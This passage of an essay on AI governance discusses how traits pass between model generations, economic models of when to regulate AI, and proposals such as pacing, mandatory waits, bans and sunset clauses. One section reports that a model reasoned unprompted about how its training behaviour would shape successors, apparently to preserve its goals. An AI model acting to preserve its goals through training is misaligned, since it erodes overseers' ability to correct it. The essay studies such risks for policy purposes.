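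A trace can pass from one model to another in several ways. Developers use existing models to write training data, grade answers and program the next system. Anthropic reported in a securities filing in October 2026 that Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. A model can also influence rival companies' models. American agencies believe that six leading Chinese developers collected answers from American models on an industrial scale to train their own. Some American companies now build products on Chinese models, so a trace that began in an American laboratory could return in a product with no visible connection to that laboratory.

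A 2025 experiment shows that traits can spread between models through data that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a liking for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. The effect generally disappeared when the two models did not share a starting point, so a developer that starts over with a different base model should inherit much less this way.

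A model might try to influence its successors. In October 2026 the safety organisation Apollo Research reported that Zhipu's model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without being asked, about how its actions during training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. Apollo reported this behaviour in one model and did not show that the reasoning had changed any later model. If such reasoning did influence later models, early choices would last longer because models would help preserve them.

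How much this matters depends on how much of a trait survives each new generation of models. If 80 per cent survives each time, 11 per cent is left after ten generations. If 99 per cent survives, 90 per cent is left. Ten generations may take a few years when developers release new models every few months. Nobody has measured the survival rate for traits that matter to governance, such as a model's willingness to accept correction.

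The evidence that imprints can be removed is stronger than the evidence that they last. Zhipu's safety training was a deliberate early choice, yet $4,400 was enough to undo most of it. Developers also change their training methods often, and each change gives them a chance to drop an old habit or lose a useful one by accident. Railways offer an encouraging precedent for reversing an established choice. Jedlička cites the American track gauge as a standard that the Civil War helped to settle, but southern railways kept using a wider gauge for two decades after the war. In 1886 they moved one rail inwards by three inches on more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days.

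Developers can retrain a model to remove a habit they have noticed, but they may never look for one that nobody suspects. Railway companies, by contrast, knew the width of their tracks and agreed on what it should be. If the same family of models writes the tests, grades the answers and produces most of the code, the tests and grading may share the inherited faults they are meant to find. An independent set of tests, written by people or by unrelated models, would cost little compared with a data centre. It would also be easier to build while there are still engineers who understand the system without relying on its own explanations.

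## When to act: economic models and current proposals

Suppose a government can regulate a new kind of AI now, or wait until it knows whether the AI is dangerous. If the AI turns out to be safe, society will lose 40 units from a rule made now that nobody can repeal, but only 10 if the government can repeal it. If the AI is dangerous, society will lose 30 units from waiting, because the companies that profit from the AI will by then be strong enough to block the rule.

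If *p* is the chance that the danger is real, waiting costs 30*p* on average. Acting now costs 40(1 − *p*) on average if the rule is permanent and 10(1 − *p*) if it can be repealed. Acting is therefore better when the chance of danger is above 57 per cent for a permanent rule and above 25 per cent for a repealable one. A government that puts the chance at 40 per cent should act only if it could repeal the rule. This is the logic behind Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that people can later correct.

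The example assumes that the government learns the truth simply by waiting. Economists have studied more realistic cases, in which knowledge arrives slowly or the company knows more than its regulator.

### Adopting AI while its harms are unknown

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. In their numerical example, the chance of a disaster is 20 per cent at the start, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors that have switched by then cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is still coming, which falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years.

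In one economic model, the best policy is to start slowly, with the sectors where misuse would do the least damage, and to speed up later. If the new technology improves output by 0.6 percentage points a year more than the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. The model's formula implies that only about 3 per cent of sectors should have switched after the first 20 years.

If the advantage is 1.8 points a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly because a more capable technology also does more harm when people misuse it. Fast growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little by comparison. In sectors where the possible damage is small, a better technology should spread faster.

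Companies left to themselves adopt a new technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage it causes. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be profitable for a social media platform but disastrous for a democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggested taxing each sector according to the harm its use of the technology could do to others, or keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low. They cited the EU's list of high-risk uses as an example, though general-purpose models later proved hard to fit into that list.

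The case for waiting depends on Acemoglu and Lensman's simplifying assumption that society learns equally fast however few sectors use the technology. If people discover harms mainly by using AI, they learn less from a slow start. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) also reached a less cautious conclusion, that making companies liable for harm works better than advance restrictions in many situations. But liability deters a company only if it expects that a court could make it pay.

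### A speed limit that the regulator will not regret

A regulator usually knows less than the company it regulates, and may not know how much less. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) looked for the rule that does best in the worst case. In their model, a company decides at each date how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back. The company learns about the dangers both by scaling up and by waiting.

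Suppose that if a company takes the next step, society will gain 10 if the technology is safe and lose 10 if it is dangerous, while the company will gain 10 or lose only 2. Society should go ahead if the chance that the technology is safe exceeds one half, but the company will go ahead if it exceeds one sixth. A company that holds back must think the chance is no higher than one sixth, and society would also hold back if it knew what the company knows. The regulator therefore only needs to limit how fast the company goes.

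Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that an "adaptive speed limit" gives the best possible guarantee. Under this policy, the regulator caps the technology at the level it would itself choose given its current information, and raises the cap only when new evidence justifies it.

Other rules can offer the same guarantee, such as a cap combined with payments to the company for scaling right up to it. But the regulator would later want to cancel the payments, because without them a company that had received bad news might stop sooner. Among the rules with the best guarantee, only the plain cap never gives the regulator a reason to change it, so a company gains nothing by speeding up or holding back in the hope of a different rule later.

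This solves the part of the commitment problem that concerns the regulator's motives. The model doesn't solve the other part, which concerns power, and instead assumes that exceeding the cap is infinitely expensive.

### Promising both safety and speed

Governments that slow AI down usually want to promise that the risk will stay low and that the delay will not let a foreign rival take the lead. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) worked out when governments can keep both promises. The answer depends on how much safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

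Gan took the numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost everything, and there is a 75 per cent chance that people irreversibly lose control of it. The government allows at most 12 months of delay and caps the risk at about 1.6 per cent per month for each of three companies.

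Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as this ceiling allows, so research would have to halve the risk almost six times. Even if a company put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them would take 17.2 months. The government has 30 months, so it cannot keep both promises under any rule unless safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes.

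Gan also found a plan that does work if productivity is at least 69 per cent of the assumed level. The company first spends a year only on safety research. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat its normal development with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and keep the others on safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent. But customers get no service for 30 months, so they lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years.

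Slowing development can also increase the risk. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that cuts the share of computing power spent on development raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points in this scenario, because dangerous models remain in use for longer before development ends. Such a rule makes the dates predictable but leaves the risk uncertain. A ceiling on risk instead leaves the dates uncertain, because the delay needed to stay under it depends on how productive safety research is. The delay is about 25 months if research is half as productive as expected, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

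The 75 per cent figure is a judgement, and much higher than most estimates. Gan cited surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk between 5 and 10 per cent. The benefit of the plan depends on this figure, but the two productivity limits do not, provided that the government lowers its ceiling in proportion.

### Pausing once AGI exists

The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counted the cost of delay in the lives of people alive today. Without superintelligence they can expect to live another 40 years on average. With it, Bostrom supposed, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately then increases average life expectancy if

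(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

where *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone. The condition holds for any risk below 97 per cent.

By the same arithmetic, a launch certain to kill 96 per cent of people would be worthwhile if the survivors lived for 1,400 years. Most people would reject that bargain, which suggests that average life expectancy is a poor guide to such decisions. Later versions of Bostrom's model give less weight to very distant or additional years of life, and the best launch date is usually later as a result.

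These versions also let safety improve over time. In many of them, the best course is to develop AGI quickly and then pause, often for a few months or a few years, before deploying it widely. Bostrom argues that this is because researchers learn fastest when they can study the actual system. Once they have found the easiest improvements, each further month of waiting adds less safety, while people continue to die of other causes.

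Bostrom left future generations for later work. The calculation therefore doesn't cover whether a hurried launch would give a few people lasting control, which is the main worry about early arrangements.

### A developer that can change its regulator

None of the four models lets a developer grow strong enough to change its regulator. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the government can still collect its taxes after the technology has spread to every sector. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's, the company can never break the cap. Gan states that the model examines what a rule can achieve if the lab follows it. Bostrom acknowledges that nobody has full control over the timing, but the calculations assume a decision-maker who does.

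The opening example shows how much this omission matters. Let *b* be the chance that companies can block the rule later, and suppose that waiting costs nothing if the government can still act in time. Waiting then costs 30*bp* on average. If a mistaken rule costs *C*, acting now is better when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + 30*b*)

| Chance that companies can block a later rule | Act now if the rule is permanent and the danger exceeds | Act now if the rule is removable and the danger exceeds |
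|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 77% |
| 50% | 73% | 40% |
| 100% | 57% | 25% |

A government that expects to keep its authority should nearly always wait for better evidence before making a rule. If it expects to lose that authority, it should act on much weaker evidence, especially if it can repeal the rule.

Adding this kind of power to the models would strengthen the case for gradual adoption, because a developer has less influence over a government whose hospitals and courts do not yet depend on it. An adaptive cap would look more vulnerable, since each revision gives the developer another chance to lobby. Bostrom's late pause would be the hardest to carry out, because someone would have to order it just after the developer had acquired AGI.

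Gan's plan would conflict with the financial commitments described in the previous section. Even the version that is cheapest for a government confident in the assumed productivity begins with seven and a half months without customers. About $44 billion of Anthropic's current commitments would fall due in that time, and a company facing such a bill would have strong reason to oppose the rule.

### Building brakes before using them

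Most recent proposals concern pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capability advances without stopping it. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but did not ask for the slowdown itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

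The signatories wrote that companies and countries are under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes them as saying that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Such tools might include ways for outsiders to check how much computing power a company uses for research.

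Granting the request is a good choice in the opening example. If AI proves harmless, the government will have wasted some money on instruments it never used. If AI proves dangerous, the government will be able to enforce a cap or a ceiling, both of which require measuring what developers are doing. But the statement leaves open who would decide whether to use the brakes, and the companies would keep most of the power if that decision stayed with them.

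In September, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the developers to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves immediately, with independent verification. The letter described this as an addition to government action, on the grounds that AI is likely to move faster than legislation. Developers could begin such an arrangement quickly, but they could also abandon it quickly unless a law replaced it while they still felt they needed one.

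### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants legislation. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared governments to the slow-moving Treebeard in *The Lord of the Rings*. It called for compulsory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Tougher rules could follow if the threat grew.

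Amodei went further in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and letting the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

Gan's scenario gives a rough idea of what such a wait could achieve. If the company did its usual amount of safety research, a 60-day wait would remove about 16 per cent of all later risk, and a 90-day wait about 22 per cent. If it put all its computing power into safety, the reductions would be about 37 and 50 per cent. The benefit therefore depends at least as much on what the company does during the wait as on how long the wait lasts. A law that set only the number of days would let the company decide how much safety research to do.

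One wait would not be enough if the final model were as dangerous as Gan assumed. If the company relied on these waits alone, it would need about six of 90 days each, with everything devoted to safety. The scenario's 12 months of delay would cover only four, so ordinary safety research between them would have to make up the difference.

The evaluators and the power to block training may matter more than the waiting period. They would give a government some of the information that only developers now have, and the authority to act on it while it could still enforce its decisions. A future Congress could also repeal the waiting period without dismissing the evaluators.

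### Prohibition

Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. *A Narrow Path*, a plan that Miotti and colleagues published in 2024, aims to prevent anyone from building it for 20 years. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes a related statement from 2025, which had more than 50,000 signatories. The statement calls for a ban until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supports it.

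In Gan's terms, a ban meets the promise about risk but not the one about delay. This choice is consistent if one thinks safety research may be far less productive than hoped, because no rule can then meet both. Acemoglu and Lensman's results also favour keeping a technology out of its most dangerous uses for a long time, but give no reason to ban harmless uses. In Bostrom's model, never launching is best only if the risk is extremely high and safety research makes almost no progress.

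A ban that worked would also stop developers from using superintelligence to become more powerful than their governments, so governments could wait without losing the power to decide later. But the ban would be less reversible than it looks, because the 2025 statement sets conditions for lifting it without naming anyone to judge whether they are met. A minority of scientists might be able to prolong the ban indefinitely, or a government that wanted superintelligence could announce that scientists agreed.

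### Asking the public

The political theorist Hélène Landemore has proposed a global citizens' assembly on AI. A lottery would select ordinary people from around the world, who would hear from experts, deliberate and make recommendations. Companies would find it harder to win members over with campaign donations or the promise of a job, because members would serve only once and would not be career politicians.

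Bostrom's results show why experts cannot settle the timing alone. People who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch because they have less to lose and less time to wait, while young and healthy people do better by waiting for AI to become safer. Two people could agree on every fact about the risk and still want different dates, so somebody has to decide how much each group's interests should count.

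A global assembly on AI would be cheap and easy to disband, so convening one early carries little risk. But it would have no power unless governments gave it some. In 2021, a Global Assembly of 100 people chosen by lottery presented a declaration on the climate crisis at a United Nations summit, and no government had to act on it. An assembly on AI would have more influence if legislatures agreed beforehand to vote on its recommendations. They would also have to convene it well before a crisis, because finding participants and interpreters across the world takes months.

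### Keeping options open

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well later. Governments would hire experts, set up secure testing, obtain information from developers and write flexible legal powers. They argue that these preparations take years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will be too late. They would spend almost any amount on preparation. In their view, even a 5 per cent chance that a measure would reduce the risks of transformative AI or help people benefit from it would easily justify its cost.

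They oppose detailed early rules because governments are bad at predicting technology and because regulations are hard to change once in place. Their example is a 1992 American law on copying music at home, which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. In the opening example, they want to avoid the cost of 40 without paying the 30.

This works only if the government can still use its new powers when it needs them. An agency that has never refused anything does not know whether developers, courts and ministers will accept a refusal. A purely preparatory agency would lack the years of practice at refusing that the inspectorate had in the first of the two imaginary countries. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation will no longer be enough once transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. They wrote in April 2026, before METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly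 doubled, so that point may be closer than they expected.

MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for a more ambitious goal, an intermediate state from which society could reach a very good future without deciding in advance what that future should be. It would keep many options open and give people time to reflect. But somebody has to stop impatient people from closing those options. For instance, a ban on claiming other star systems needs an authority strong enough to enforce it, and that authority might be tempted to claim them for itself.

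### Rules that expire

Explicitly temporary agreements are a more modest way to keep options open. Two countries could agree to limit AI training for two years, and would then have to negotiate again. A domestic law can do the same with a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it.

A sunset clause benefits whichever side is stronger when the rule expires. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes an American proposal that would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, but let them regulate how companies deploy those models. In return, an independent body would tell developers how to reduce catastrophic risks. If developers gain influence during those three years, they may be able to get the limit on states renewed.

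The opposite would happen to a temporary restriction on the developers themselves, because they would only have to block its renewal, which is usually easier than repealing a law. A legislature that expects developers to grow stronger should therefore put expiry dates on what it gives them but not on the duties it imposes on them. Countries without nuclear weapons had a similar advantage until 1995, when they agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely.

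### Whether pacing protects today's leaders

David Sacks, the former White House adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. There are grounds for suspicion. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Sam Altman as saying that OpenAI helped shape the employees' statement, and thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. OpenAI's June blueprint for federal rules gave far more detail on overriding state laws than on who would assess its models or what thresholds they would use.

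Companies can also support a rule because they fear an accident, and we cannot tell from their support alone which motive is stronger. The rule's design is better evidence. Suppose one developer is five points ahead of another on an index of capability, and both gain 14 points a year. The follower is then about four months behind. If a law halves everyone's progress, the gap remains five points, but the follower is now almost nine months behind. If the law instead caps the level anyone may reach by a given date, the leader has to stop at the cap and the follower can catch up.

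Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit is of the second kind, so it favours competition more than a uniform slowdown would. Amodei's waiting period would help followers if it applied only to models beyond the current frontier, but would hold them back if every developer had to wait after each large improvement.

### The cost of delay and the advantage to rivals

Bostrom pointed out that 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could have saved all of them, a 90-day delay would lead to about 15 million deaths, or 0.2 per cent of the world's population. Counting only lives, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by at least 0.2 percentage points. If that chance is 1 per cent and the delay removes 22 per cent of it, as in Gan's scenario, the delay would on average save slightly more lives than it loses. If the chance is 5 per cent, it would save many more.

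A 20-year ban is much harder to justify in this way. On the same assumptions, it would lead to about 1.2 billion deaths that would otherwise be prevented, so to be justified it would have to lower the chance that everyone dies by about 15 percentage points. The calculation overestimates the deaths caused by both delays, because no technology would end all deaths on the day of its launch. It also leaves out future generations, for whom a few decades' delay would matter little compared with extinction.

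Rivals limit how long one country can wait alone. The AI Futures Project estimated that the leading country was four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. One 90-day wait would use up a quarter of that year. Longer delays would require an agreement with the rival, and therefore the kind of verification that the employees asked governments to develop in their statement. A country that developed verification early could offer to negotiate while still ahead, as the United States did in 1946, but with a better way to check whether the other side was complying.

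Bostrom listed other ways a pause could backfire. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to accept another when they needed it. One that exempted national security might move AI research into the military, where fewer outsiders could watch it and a coup would be easier to prepare.

A third worry is that unused computing power would accumulate during a pause and cause a dangerous leap afterwards. In Gan's scenario, an early 12-month pause with such a buildup lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, even if nobody learns anything from it, because the company passes through the dangerous stages more quickly. But this assumes that going twice as fast makes each month only twice as dangerous. If haste caused enough mistakes to raise the danger further, the early pause could increase the risk.

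### Temporary powers that become permanent

Enforcing a pause would require powers such as the right to inspect data centres and shut them down. Bostrom warned that this enforcement system could push a society towards totalitarianism, and that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban.

Expiry dates offer only partial protection. Britain brought back income tax in 1842 as a three-year measure, and Parliament still renews it every year. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Congress let investigators demand a wide range of business records under a provision due to expire in 2005. Congress kept extending it, and it lapsed only in 2020.

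This weakens the case for acting early on a removable rule. If such a rule has a one-in-three chance of becoming permanent, the expected loss from adopting it by mistake rises from 10 to 20. The government should then act only if the chance of danger exceeds 40 per cent, instead of 25. Legislators could make permanence less likely by requiring a larger majority at each renewal, but a developer that wanted the rule to end would then need fewer allies to block renewal.
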